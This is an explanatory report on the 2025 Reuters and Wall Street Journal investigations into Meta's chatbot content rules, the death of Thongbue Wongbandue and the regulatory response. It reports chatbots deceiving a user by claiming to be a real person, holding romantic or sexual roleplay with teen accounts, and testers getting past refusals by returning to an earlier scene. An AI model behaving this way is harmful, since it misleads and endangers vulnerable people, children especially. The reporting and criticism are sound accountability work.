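# The August 2025 Reuters report on Meta's chatbot rules for conversations with children

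## Meta's chatbots and what was known about them before August 2025

On 14 August 2025 the news agency Reuters disclosed an internal rulebook from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" (the Standards), allowed Meta's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. The reporter, Jeff Horwitz, published a second story the same day about a man who died on his way to meet a Meta chatbot. Both stories were part of the work that won Horwitz and a colleague the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting.

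### Meta AI and the AI characters

Meta AI is the company's general assistant. People reach it through the search bar or an icon in Meta's apps, and use it to look things up, make images or talk. An AI character is a chatbot with a name, a picture and a life story. Meta made a few, but users made most of them by customising a template. Horwitz, then at The Wall Street Journal, reported in *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) that the characters ran on the same technology as the assistant, and that both could play the user's romantic partner (romantic roleplay).

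Meta opened these products to users aged 13 and older, but not all of them stayed open to teenagers. The Wall Street Journal reported that in late 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed to block accounts registered to teenagers from using user-made characters. In spring 2025, the technology site 404 Media tried to open AI Studio, Meta's tool for making and finding characters, from accounts with under-18 birthdates and got an error page. Meta AI itself remained available to users 13 and older.

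Other companies, such as Replika and Character.AI, offered companions as separate products, which a user had to find, download and sign up for. Meta put its chatbots in apps people already used. Horwitz told Hendrix (2025), in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, "Here, it's just literally in your inbox." Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Reuters that people have learned to treat direct messages as a personal space, so a chatbot that appears there seems more human than it otherwise would.

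The placement also made the chatbots easy for parents to miss, and those who had agreed to Instagram years earlier were never asked to make a new decision. The advocacy group ParentsTogether Action (2025) cited surveys in which only one in three parents of children who used AI chatbots knew they did, and it partly blamed companies for quietly adding the technology to familiar apps.

### How written rules shape a chatbot

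A chatbot's language model generates each reply from patterns it learned in training, so nobody writes the replies in advance. Developers steer the model largely by having reviewers judge samples. A reviewer reads a prompt and the model's reply, then marks the reply as acceptable or not under a set of written rules, which are meant to keep judgments consistent across reviewers. Developers can use these judgments to train the model further, so that it produces fewer replies of the rejected kind, and to test how often a new version gives unacceptable replies.

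Horwitz told Hendrix that Meta's employees and contract workers consulted the Standards to decide what counted as an acceptable outcome for any given prompt. Meta noted in the document that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", and Horwitz took "acceptable" to mean that the company would not adjust the model merely because it had produced such a reply.

If a rule permits a behaviour, nobody trains the model out of its existing tendency towards it, but the rule does not script the chatbot's replies. A prohibition works only as well as the training and testing behind it, so a model can break a rule that its developers sincerely intended it to follow. It is therefore hard to infer a company's rules from its chatbots' behaviour, which was the only evidence outsiders had before August 2025.

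### From celebrity personas to companions

In September 2023 Meta launched Meta AI and 28 characters in the United States, many of them played by celebrities. The cast list in Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) includes light entertainment, such as Tom Brady as a wisecracking sports debater and Snoop Dogg as a dungeon master, but also companions. Kendall Jenner played Billie, a "ride-or-die companion", and the craft influencer LaurDIY played a "companion for Gen Z". Meta said it was rolling the characters out slowly and had built in safeguards. By November Fortune (2023) was reporting that parents and therapists worried about how the celebrity chatbots would affect teenagers.

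Meta then released its chatbots more widely. According to a January 2026 Reuters story about the New Mexico attorney general's child-safety lawsuit against Meta, the company released the companion chatbots in early 2024. Aaj TV published the story as *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*. In July 2024 Meta dropped the celebrity personas, which Fast Company Middle East described as an abandoned project. On 29 July it began opening AI Studio to the American public, announcing, "Anyone can create AI characters" (Meta, 2024).

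Users immediately took the characters in a romantic direction. A Business Insider reporter spent one day of the launch week messaging them and ended up with "six new boyfriends and four new girlfriends", two of which had proposed a date. Out reported that Connor Hayes, a Meta vice-president, said people had created hundreds of thousands of characters by the end of the year. He expected the characters eventually to exist on the platforms much as ordinary accounts do. His remark drew attention to some of Meta's own AI-run profiles. After a backlash, the company deleted those profiles in January 2025 (Ma, 2025, *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them*) but kept the characters users had made.

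Zuckerberg made his public case for digital companions in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15. He thought AI would probably not replace in-person friendships, and that the stigma around virtual companions would fade as society found the words to explain their value. When Patel asked how to keep such relationships healthy, Zuckerberg replied that being too prescriptive at the outset "often cuts off value", and that when a designer thinks a habit is bad and the user finds it valuable, the user is usually right.

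That argument is reasonable for adults who know they are talking to a chatbot, but much weaker for a 13-year-old, and Zuckerberg did not mention children in his answer. People who spoke to Horwitz said Zuckerberg had complained inside Meta that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

### What reporters had already found

The first warning about children in this series of stories came in February 2025. According to the student paper Scribe Wilcox, the business magazine Fast Company reported that Meta was doing a poor job of moderating suggestive characters on AI Studio, including some that their makers had designed to be underage. Jackson (2025), in *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, summarizes the finding as Instagram chatbots that could become hyper-sexual while appearing as children. Fast Company's report concerned adults indulging a fantasy about minors,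 which is a separate danger from minors being drawn into romance.

Horwitz's investigation for The Wall Street Journal, published on 26 April, covered both. It began with accounts from people who had worked on the chatbots, who described alarm among staff in several departments. The newspaper then ran its own tests, holding hundreds of conversations with Meta AI and user-made characters over several months from January 2025. Its testers posed as users of different ages. They registered some Instagram accounts as belonging to 13-year-olds, and began some chats by giving an age and school grade.

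Meta AI engaged in sexual roleplay on those accounts and sometimes escalated it. It also did this in voices licensed from actors, including John Cena and Kristen Bell, although Meta had assured the actors it would not use their voices for sexually explicit talk. The assistant often refused at first or steered towards something innocent, such as building a snowman, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. The vast majority of the user-made companions that Meta recommended as "popular" would take part in sexual scenarios with adults, and at least one of those presented itself as a 12-year-old.

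Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative. "It's not just fringe, it's hypothetical," a spokesman said of how the newspaper had used the product. Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the replies that users under 18 received over 30 days, according to Nerds Chalk's *Meta’s Celebrity AI Chatbots Caught Having Sexual Conversations with Users*.

The objection is partly valid, because testers who look for a failure will find it more often than ordinary users do, and the newspaper's method could not show how common such conversations were. But the share of all replies that were of this kind does not show how many teenagers received one, and with an audience of Meta's size, a tiny share could still affect many children. Meta's own staff had also found that the chatbots would have such conversations. One employee wrote in an internal note that "within a few prompts,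 the AI will violate its rules", even when the user had given an age of 13.

Meta nevertheless built a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers, which refused to go beyond kissing. In the last days before publication, the newspaper's testers could still often get sexual roleplay from Meta AI after saying that they were underage. The restriction seems to have depended on the birthdate in the account. If so, a child who had signed up with a false birthdate would have got the adult version. The teen version also restricted only sex and still allowed romance with teenagers.

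Within days, on 29 April, senators wrote to Zuckerberg, calling the conduct "a flagrant violation" of parents' trust in a letter published by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2025). On 27 May the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and colleagues from 27 other states wrote to Meta's chief legal officer, noting that nearly a billion people used Meta AI each month. They asked whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic roleplay, whether users under 18 could still access it, and whether Meta intended to stop that. They wanted answers by 10 June. They sent this letter eleven weeks before the Reuters report, but by Meta's own account the company removed the passages on children only in August, after Reuters had asked about them.

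The newspaper's sources said that Meta had deliberately loosened its limits on romantic roleplay, but the test conversations did not establish whether Meta's rules allowed such conversations with children or the chatbots were breaking those rules. Answering that question required seeing the rules. Horwitz moved to Reuters in the early summer and continued the same project, which, he told Hendrix, "spanned two employers". The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms from AI systems, files the two investigations together as *Incident 1040*.

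### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

The companion story of 14 August was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in Piscataway, New Jersey, who had retired because of a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked him a dementia screening. Apart from his family, Facebook was his main social outlet.

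There he came across "Big sis Billie", one of the few characters Meta had made itself. The character was left over from Meta's 2023 Kendall Jenner persona. Meta had replaced Jenner's likeness with a stylised picture of another dark-haired woman but kept the old greeting, which describes Billie as the user's "older sister and confidante".

Wongbandue's family gave Reuters the full transcript, which is about a thousand words long. It begins with him typing a single letter, apparently by mistake. He addressed Billie as his sister and said that he had suffered a stroke, was confused and liked her. Horwitz reported that he never expressed a wish for romantic roleplay. The chatbot's messages were nevertheless flirtatious from early on, and later ones professed more than sisterly love and proposed meeting in person. He repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. The chatbot replied, "I'm REAL," and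 when he asked for an address, it gave him one in New York with a door code.

On 25 March he packed a bag. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his wife hid his phone. His son called the police, who said they could not stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking tag. He left for the train in the evening, fell near a car park on a Rutgers University campus, and died on 28 March after three days on life support. The family opened his messages only after the fall, and learned who the friend in New York was.

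In a notice at the top of the chat, Meta disclosed that AI generated Billie's messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate. It also put "AI" in small type under the character's name. But Billie's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen, and the profile picture had a blue check mark next to it, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. "Why did it have to lie?" his daughter Julie asked. She thought he would probably have stayed home if Billie had answered his question honestly.

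Reuters found no restriction in the Standards on chatbots telling users they were real people, as Billie did, or proposing to meet. By then, New York and Maine had passed laws requiring disclosure that a chatbot is not a person. New York's law also requires a reminder at least every three hours.

The case is indirect evidence about children, because Wongbandue was an adult and Meta's policy allowed romantic roleplay with adults. He also died of a fall, and his death certificate lists "blunt force injuries of the neck". He was hurrying to a station in the dark because the chatbot had invited him, but Horwitz acknowledged in his conversation with Hendrix that "a lot of bad luck" was involved. The gap in the rules, however, applied to users of any age, so a 13-year-old who asked Meta AI whether it was real had no more protection under the Standards than Wongbandue did.

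Meta declined to comment on the death. Four months later, a Reuters reporter started conversations with Big sis Billie and other Meta characters. The characters routinely offered themselves as love interests and often claimed to be real people. Billie suggested a date at a real rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan.

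## What the document allowed, what it forbade and how Meta answered

The Standards allowed Meta's chatbots to be romantic with children but not sexual. If the same rules already applied in early 2025, the sexual roleplay that The Wall Street Journal's testers got on accounts registered to 13-year-olds broke them, but a romance that stopped short of sex would not have. Horwitz quoted many of the rules in his two stories, which are both on the Pulitzer Prizes website.

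### How an entry worked

The document ran to more than 200 pages, with hundreds of examples and notes, and covered Meta AI and the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. One entry, which Horwitz read aloud to Hendrix, began with a prompt that a user might type, followed by a reply marked as acceptable and an explanation in the form of a general rule beginning "It is acceptable to". Some entries also included an unacceptable reply to show reviewers where the limit was. For image requests, Meta included sample pictures labelled the same way.

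Reviewers would rarely see a message that matched one of the document's prompts word for word, but they could apply the explanation given with each prompt to any similar message. An example about one imaginary child therefore worked as a general rule. Horwitz stressed to Hendrix that the Standards were "an operational document", not loose thoughts about what the guidelines should be.

### The rules on children

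The broadest rule made it acceptable "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* includes two sample replies to a high-school student's flirtatious question about plans for the evening. In the acceptable reply, the chatbot plays the student's lover, describes physical intimacy and declares its love. The reply is unacceptable if it makes explicit that the two are about to have sex.

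Meta prohibited chatbots from describing "sexual actions" to a child in roleplay, which is what separates the two replies. But the chatbot plays the student's lover in both, and the reply marked acceptable still strongly implies that sex will follow. A reviewer who followed the entry would have rejected the explicit wording but accepted the romantic relationship.

Meta also made it acceptable "to describe a child in terms that evidence their attractiveness". In the entry that Horwitz read to Hendrix, the user gives an age of eight and asks what the chatbot thinks of them and their body. The acceptable reply is lavish praise. Whoever wrote the entry knew that the imaginary user was eight, so the reply can't be explained as a chatbot mistaking a child for an adult.

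The document barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 "in terms that indicate they are sexually desirable". The forbidden example is more overtly physical than the permitted one, but both praise a child's body, and Reuters quoted no test for telling admiration from desire. Reviewers would have had to go by tone and could easily have disagreed about the same reply. A model trained on inconsistent judgments would learn the limit poorly.

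The limit also covers only children under 13, and none of the published extracts sets the same limit for users aged 13 to 17. Read literally, the sentence gave a reviewer no reason to reject a reply that called a 15-year-old sexually desirable, as long as the reply described no sexual act. Another page of the document may have prohibited such replies. If none did, this prohibition protected only children too young to have an account, since Meta requires users to be at least 13.

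In a letter to Zuckerberg, US senator Markey (2025) complained that Meta repeatedly used children in its examples even though it supposedly bars them from its platforms. He asked whether its chatbots would stop or flag a chat if a user claimed to be under 13. Planning for such users was sensible, because children do sign up with false birthdates. But one would expect the model answer to an eight-year-old to end the conversation or at least change the subject, and in the sample reply the chatbot carries on. The entry did not prevent a chatbot from refusing, but the published part did not call for a refusal.

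### Race, false information and advice

Some of Meta's prohibitions were conventional. Meta AI could not give definitive legal, medical or financial advice in phrases such as "I recommend", or encourage users to break the law. It also could not use hate speech, but Meta made an exception that allowed it to "create statements that demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics", such as race or religion.

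In the document's example, a user asks for a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The reply Meta deemed acceptable, as Engadget quoted it, states this as fact and cites average IQ test scores. Meta prohibited replies that "dehumanize" a group, for instance by comparing its members to animals.

The sample reply presents the claim in the assistant's own voice, not as an argument that racists make. This weakens a possible defence of the carve-out, that a writing tool should help people draft arguments they do not hold, as a debating student might need to. The carve-out also undoes much of the ban on hate speech, since demeaning people for their race is a large part of what the term ordinarily means. Meta's rules on children had the same weakness, because they prohibited only the more extreme versions of the conduct.

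Meta AI could also write false content as long as it acknowledged that the content was untrue. Meta's example was an article alleging that a living member of the British royal family has chlamydia, a claim Meta noted was "verifiably false." The article was allowed if it carried a disclaimer.

Meta does not seem to have required even that for false medical information. In another example, a chatbot tells someone that doctors typically treat stage 4 colon cancer, the most advanced stage, by poking the stomach with healing quartz crystals. Meta called this "obviously incorrect" but allowed it because "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". The user's only warning would have been the general notice at the start of a chat that information may be inaccurate.

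This permission is odd given the ban on definitive medical advice, because a frightened patient could act on a description of a treatment as well as on a recommendation. The two rules stopped Meta AI from recommending even a sound treatment but let it describe a useless one as standard.

Meta may have left accuracy out of the rules because language models make factual errors, reviewers cannot research every reply, and another team may have been responsible for measuring how often the chatbots were wrong. But the reply in the cancer entry was recognisably false without any research, and a reviewer who saw an equally obvious and dangerous falsehood would still have had to pass it.

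Billie's claim to be human was another falsehood that the Standards did not forbid. After the two stories appeared, *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025) collected comments from nine specialists. Livia Garofalo of the research institute Data & Society thought a notice at the start of a chat was not enough. She wanted firm and frequent reminders that a chatbot is not real, and noted that children take years to develop their own judgment of what is real. Robert Mahari of Stanford University doubted that a one-line disclaimer would be enough, partly because a chatbot can later contradict it.

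### Images of celebrities and violence

Meta was stricter about sexual images of public figures, for which a disclaimer was not enough. In its examples, Meta AI had to reject requests to show the singer Taylor Swift naked or with "enormous breasts". If a user asked for Swift topless and covering herself with her hands, the assistant could instead produce a picture of her holding an enormous fish. The entry included that picture next to the topless one, which Meta had labelled unacceptable.

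The fish example is comic, but it is also a well-written rule. Meta had worked out how a chatbot could turn down a sexual request without lecturing the user or ending the conversation. A similar deflection would have suited the entry about the eight-year-old.

For violent images, Meta mostly drew its lines by how severe the violence was:

| User's request | Acceptable image | Unacceptable image |
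|---|---|---|
| Kids fighting | A boy punches a girl in the face | One small girl impales another, in a realistic style |
| A man disembowelling a woman | A man threatens a woman with a chainsaw | The man attacks her with it |
| Hurting an old man | Someone punches or kicks him | Death or gore |

Reuters did not report separate image rules for teenagers. Either Meta had none, or they were in a part of the document that Reuters did not describe.

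### Hosting content and producing it

Social media companies have long had rules about violent, sexual and racist posts, and some of those rules are permissive. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, distinguished between a platform that allows a user to post troubling content and one that produces it. She said the law has no answers yet, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question". She was puzzled that Meta would let its chatbots generate some of this material, such as the passage on race.

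When a racist paragraph on Facebook is written by a user, Meta decides only whether to leave it up, and can defend a permissive rule as respect for its users' freedom of speech. When Meta AI writes the paragraph, the words come from Meta's own system, and Meta has told its reviewers that such text is acceptable. Horwitz made the same point to Hendrix, saying that a company cannot call itself just a platform when its own chatbot produced the content.

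Hendrix noted that some civil society groups regard a chatbot's output as partly the expression of the people who made it and the people who use it. This view supports an argument against restricting the output, since doing so may also infringe a user's right to receive information. User-made characters complicate the question because the user writes the persona and Meta's model writes the lines. The argument has some force when an adult asks for text. It is much weaker when a child is talking to a chatbot that Meta has placed in the child's inbox, because it is hard to defend a child's freedom to receive romantic messages from a company.

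Meta sometimes held its own output to a higher standard than its users' posts. Horwitz was fairly sure that a user could post some fan art of Swift that Meta AI was not allowed to generate. With children, the standard for chatbots was lower. He was confident that Meta would not let a human user talk to a child the way the sample replies did.

### Meta's answer

Meta removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children, along with the sample replies. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company should never have allowed such conversations. He told Reuters that the examples and notes "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Stone said those policies prohibited "content that sexualizes children and sexualized role play between adults and minors". He acknowledged that Meta had enforced the prohibition inconsistently.

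Meta gave other outlets a longer version of its statement, which is quoted in Axios' *Meta chatbot flirting with children requires investigation, senator says* (2025) and the BBC's *Meta investigated over AI having 'sensual' chats with children*. The company said that, separately from its policies, it had "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" in which its teams worked through imagined cases. Meta told Engadget that the passages were erroneous notes, not the policy.

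This explanation is possible. Several teams contributing hundreds of examples could well make mistakes, and outsiders have seen neither the policies that Meta contrasted with the notes nor most of the Standards. Reuters reviewed the document but published only extracts, presumably the most striking ones, so readers cannot tell how typical they were or whether other pages qualified them. In September, Markey asked Meta for a copy of the document and an account of how staff add examples and who approves them.

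But the extracts don't fit the explanation well. The document permitted romantic conversations in a general rule as well as in an example. The unacceptable replies suggest that someone had thought about where the limit should be, and senior staff had approved the document, according to its own text. The difference between a policy and a note would also have mattered little to a contract worker who used the document to mark replies, because the worker would have passed a reply if a note marked it as acceptable.

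Inconsistent enforcement of a sound rule can explain only some of the chatbots' failures. Reviewers who applied these entries faithfully would have passed romantic replies to children, so other failures would have come from following the instructions.

The policy and the notes may also have contradicted each other less than Stone suggested. The Standards treated "sensual" and "sexual" as different things. Meta's staff could have believed that a romantic chat did not sexualise a child, and that the examples therefore complied with the policy. If so, they misunderstood the policy, and deleting a few examples would not correct that.

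Meta kept the provisions that let chatbots give false information and engage in romantic roleplay with adults. Stone said the company had not revised the other passages Reuters had raised, which, as Axios noted, included the one on race. Meta had no comment on the examples about race, the British royal, Swift or violence. The rule on describing a child's attractiveness was presumably removed, since Stone said Meta had removed "the examples and notes in question", but Reuters described the deleted portions only as those on flirting and romantic roleplay.

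Stone said that Meta was still revising the document, and the company declined to give Reuters the updated version. Outsiders could not check whether Meta had prohibited romantic replies to children or had only deleted the permission for them, which would have given reviewers no reason to reject such replies. In a letter of 19 August published by Senator Schatz's office (2025), senators told Meta that it was "unclear" what the revisions entailed and whether they covered violent and false content for children. The programmer Simon Willison understood why Meta had kept the Standards confidential but found it frustrating. Willison (2025) wrote that such documents are some of the best available documentation of how AI systems can be expected to behave.

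## The reaction, and what Meta changed

In the five months after the Reuters report, Meta banned romance between its chatbots and minors in the rules its contractors used, announced new controls for parents, and then stopped teenagers from using its AI characters. Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant throughout.

### The first days

Child-safety campaigners did not believe the passages on children were a mistake. Common Dreams quoted Shelby Knox of ParentsTogether Action, who called the rules "a system designed to normalize inappropriate interactions with minors". The published extracts show that Meta permitted romantic conversations with children, but not that it wanted to make them normal. Current and former employees described a more ordinary motive to Reuters, saying the document reflected the company's emphasis on getting people to use the chatbots more.

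Earlier in the year, a tester for ParentsTogether Action had posed as a 14-year-old, and Meta AI encouraged a relationship with an adult. This is arguably more dangerous than the Standards' examples, in which the chatbot plays the lover, because the assistant was giving a child advice about a real person. One exchange can't show how often Meta AI gave such advice.

Common Dreams also doubted that Meta would soon tighten its rule on racist statements. Meta had just hired the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to advise it on bias in its AI products. The job was part of the settlement of a lawsuit in which Starbuck said Meta AI had falsely placed him at the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. His complaint was about a false statement, so the hiring is weak evidence about the rule on race. Meta's admission that it had not revised the passage is better evidence.

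Some experts thought the outrage was too narrow. In comments Hendrix collected, Robert Mahari pointed out that Thongbue Wongbandue was an adult, and said that anyone who is lonely may be vulnerable to a companion that has no needs of its own. He worried that policymakers would concentrate on age limits and leave adults with few safeguards. Nearly every change Meta later announced was for teenagers.

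Mahari wanted policymakers to look at how companies make money from companion chatbots. If a company earns more when people spend longer with a chatbot, it has a reason to make the chatbot addictive. He suggested intervening after someone has used a chatbot for a certain amount of time, and perhaps requiring training from a neutral third party before a user can unlock romantic features. A time limit would probably not have helped Wongbandue, whose exchange with Big sis Billie was only about a thousand words. Training might have helped if it had made clear to him that Billie was not a person.

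He did not expect lawsuits to solve the problem. The harm often comes from what a user does after talking to the chatbot, such as travelling to meet it, so it is hard to prove that the company caused the harm. He thought the law would have to require responsible design instead.

After reading the Reuters story, Simon Willison wanted AI companies to be more open about decisions of this kind. If Meta had published the Standards, parents and researchers could have objected to the entry about the eight-year-old long before a reporter obtained them. Publication would also help people word requests to get around the rules, but that is a weak reason for hiding what a chatbot is allowed to say to a child.

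### What Congress and the states demanded

On 15 August Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of the Senate's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, opened an investigation. In his letter to Zuckerberg, Hawley (2025) said he intended to learn who had approved the policies, how long they had been in effect, and what Meta had done to stop the conduct. He would also examine whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards.

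He gave the company until 19 September to produce five groups of documents:

- every draft and final version of the Standards, including regional variants and the policies before and after them
- a list of the products they governed, with the methods Meta used to enforce them and to protect minors
- safety reviews and incident reports on subjects such as romantic roleplay, medical advice and meetings in person
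- what Meta had told users, advertisers, app stores and regulators about the safety of minors
- records showing who decided to revise the document, when and why

The drafts were probably the most valuable item, because investigators could compare them to see when the passages on children were added and whether anyone had tried to remove them. That would test Meta's claim that the passages were an error. Hawley also asked what Meta does when it does not know a user's age, which mattered because the separate teen version of Meta AI seems to have depended on the birthdate in the account.

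Four days later the Democrat Brian Schatz, the Republican Katie Britt and eight other senators, including Hawley, sent Zuckerberg a letter with 11 questions, which Schatz's office published. Most of the questions asked Meta for commitments, including to keep its chatbots out of romantic relationships with children, make its disclosures more visible, and stop targeting advertising at users under 18. The senators also asked how Meta weighed safety measures against getting a product to market, and the most time a minor should spend with a chatbot. They wanted answers by 1 September, along with the updated policies and the names of the people or teams who had approved the original ones.

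In late August 44 state attorneys general also wrote to Meta and other AI companies, demanding better protection for children.

Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, went further than his colleagues. On 8 September he told Meta to stop giving minors any access to its chatbots until it could show that they did not endanger children's privacy and safety. He had first made this request in September 2023, the month Meta launched the celebrity characters, warning that the company was "rushing out a product prematurely". Meta replied that October and confirmed that it trained its models on teenagers' conversations. According to Markey, it ignored his question about whether it had studied the chatbots' social and emotional effects on young users, and he asked it again in 2025.

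Schatz and his colleagues assumed that teenagers would keep using the chatbots under better rules. Markey wanted Meta to prove that the product was safe before teenagers used it. His demand would take away a tool they could use for schoolwork, and he accepted that well-supervised chatbots might benefit their users. But it did not depend on Meta's training and filters working, and The Wall Street Journal's testers had repeatedly got past those, even after Meta built a stricter version for teenagers.

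In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened a formal inquiry into companion chatbots. It involved Meta and other companies, including Alphabet, Snap, OpenAI and xAI, according to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*.

Hawley's subcommittee then held a hearing at which three parents described how chatbots had harmed their children. Zuckerberg turned down an invitation to testify, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2025). On 18 September Hawley extended the investigation to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap. He also sent Meta a second letter with 14 further requests and a deadline of 17 October (Hawley, 2025).

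None of the 14 requests mentions the Standards. They are about harm to children from chatbots in general: what research the company had done and whether anyone had suppressed it, which features it had designed to keep people talking, and how many minors used the product and at what hours. One request was for the number of times someone had registered with a birthdate that made them under 13 and changed it to an older one within an hour. That figure would give a rough count of the children who learned they were too young and then gave a false age.

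The first letter still applied after the second, and the Standards were still due the next day. Meta missed that deadline and then handed over a first set of documents, the last publicly known step in the inquiry. Some answers to Hawley's questions came from the New Mexico case instead.

### The rewritten rules

Meta had said in August that it was updating the limits on its chatbots. What this meant for reviewers became clearer when Business Insider obtained the guidelines that contractors were using to train the chatbots and published an excerpt. According to Engadget, Meta now told contractors to treat the following as unacceptable:

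- anything that "enables, encourages, or endorses" the sexual abuse of children
- romantic roleplay with a minor
- romantic roleplay when someone asks the chatbot to play a minor
- advice to minors about physical contact that could be romantic or intimate

The second item reverses the old rule. Reviewers using the Standards had to judge where romance became sex, but the new guidelines let them reject a reply because it is romantic, which is much easier to judge. In August, Meta had said only that it had removed the passages, and the excerpt shows that it went on to write a prohibition.

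The ban on chatbots playing minors applies even when the user is an adult, and addresses a different danger, the underage characters that Fast Company reported on in February 2025. The ban on advice would cover much of what ParentsTogether Action's tester heard from Meta AI. It is also broad enough that a cautious reviewer might reject a helpful answer to a 16-year-old who asks how to turn down a kiss, because the question is about romantic physical contact. Meta let the chatbots discuss subjects such as abuse, provided they did not enable or encourage it, so a child who wanted help could still bring it up.

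The old document's ban on calling a child sexually desirable covered only children under 13. Engadget describes the new prohibitions as applying to minors generally. But Business Insider published only part of the guidelines, so a lower age limit could remain elsewhere in them.

Contractors can apply these rules only if they know the user is a minor. Meta's rewrite removed the instruction to accept romantic replies, but teenagers could still receive them.

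### Parental controls

In mid-October Meta said its AIs would give teenagers replies inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and over. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that the AIs should avoid replies that "would feel out of place in an age-appropriate movie". The following April, after an agreement with the MPA (the American film industry's trade group), Meta added a note to the post saying that the MPA had not helped set the standard and did not endorse it.

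Films are a poor guide to this problem. Many films for 13-year-olds contain a love story, but the viewer is only watching the characters, whereas a chatbot speaks to the child directly. A declaration of love that suits such a film could still be the kind of reply that caused the scandal. For romance, the contractors' flat ban is the more useful rule.

Mosseri and Wang announced new controls for parents in a post on 17 October. Parents would be able to switch off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see which topics their teenager had discussed with the characters and with Meta AI. Meta planned to introduce the controls on Instagram early in 2026, in English, in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Fortune (2025) pointed out that parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI. This exception was significant because Meta AI had engaged in sexual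 roleplay on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

Meta had already restricted teenagers to a limited group of characters on topics such as education, sports and hobbies, and had designed the characters to avoid inappropriate conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. It also used AI to identify users who were probably teenagers and gave them the same protections even if they said they were adults, which partly addresses the problem of false birthdates. But the new controls still relied on parents to use them, and in the surveys that ParentsTogether Action cited, most parents of children who used chatbots did not know their children used them.

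### Meta closes the AI characters to teenagers

Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters before it had delivered the controls. On 23 January 2026 it said the suspension would take effect worldwide in the coming weeks, as Reuters reported in *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026). It applied to anyone who had given Meta a teenager's birthdate and anyone Meta suspected of being a teenager.

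In an update to the October post, Meta gave a commercial reason for the decision, saying it was building a new version of the characters "to give people an even better experience". It did not mention romance. The jury trial in the New Mexico case began ten days later, on 2 February, but the dates alone can't show that the trial hurried the decision.

Markey had now got part of what he asked for. Teenagers lost the characters but kept the assistant.

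Then in April, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), the company began showing supervising parents the topics their teenager had raised with Meta AI over the past seven days. The feature started in five countries. Parents see broad categories that they can open for more detail; "Health and Wellbeing", for example, may include fitness, physical health and mental health (The American Bazaar, 2026).

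Parents can see a list of the topics their teenager asked about, but not the conversations. This protects a teenager who has a private question, but it also limits what parents can find out. They learn little about how the chatbot answered, and the problem with the Standards was the answers they permitted. If a teenager asked for help with an essay and received a flirtatious reply, the list might show only schoolwork.

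In July Meta added an alert for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, to tell them if their teenager discussed suicide or self-harm with Meta AI, according to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). Meta also said it was using feedback from more than 75 clinicians to improve the assistant's replies, and was working on ways to alert first responders when someone seemed to be at imminent risk. Schatz and his colleagues had asked in August 2025 whether Meta had a way of referring children at risk of self-harm to mental health services.

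On 5 October 2026, Meta extended parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Parents can also replace the app's default 13+ setting with a stricter one that further limits the kinds of conversation a teenager can have.

Meta does not appear to have brought the characters back for teenagers. In July 2026 its post still carried the January notice and did not mention a new version, and the October change was about the assistant. Meta has said that the promised parental controls will apply to the new characters, but it has announced no other conditions for their return and has not set a date.

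### A ban in New Mexico

On 6 August 2026 Bryan Biedscheid, a judge in Santa Fe, ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) also requires Meta to stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor.

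Biedscheid scorned one part of Meta's case. He wrote that the company had spent considerable time arguing that teenagers work around its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as instructed. He thought Meta should have expected misuse. His reasoning also weakens the company's complaint in April 2025 that The Wall Street Journal's tests were manipulative, because a company that knows teenagers will push against its limits should want to know what happens when they do.

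The word "prevent" sets a stricter standard for Meta than the contractors' guidelines did. In New Mexico, a chatbot's romantic reply to a teenager could breach a court order even if Meta's reviewers had rejected every such reply in training.

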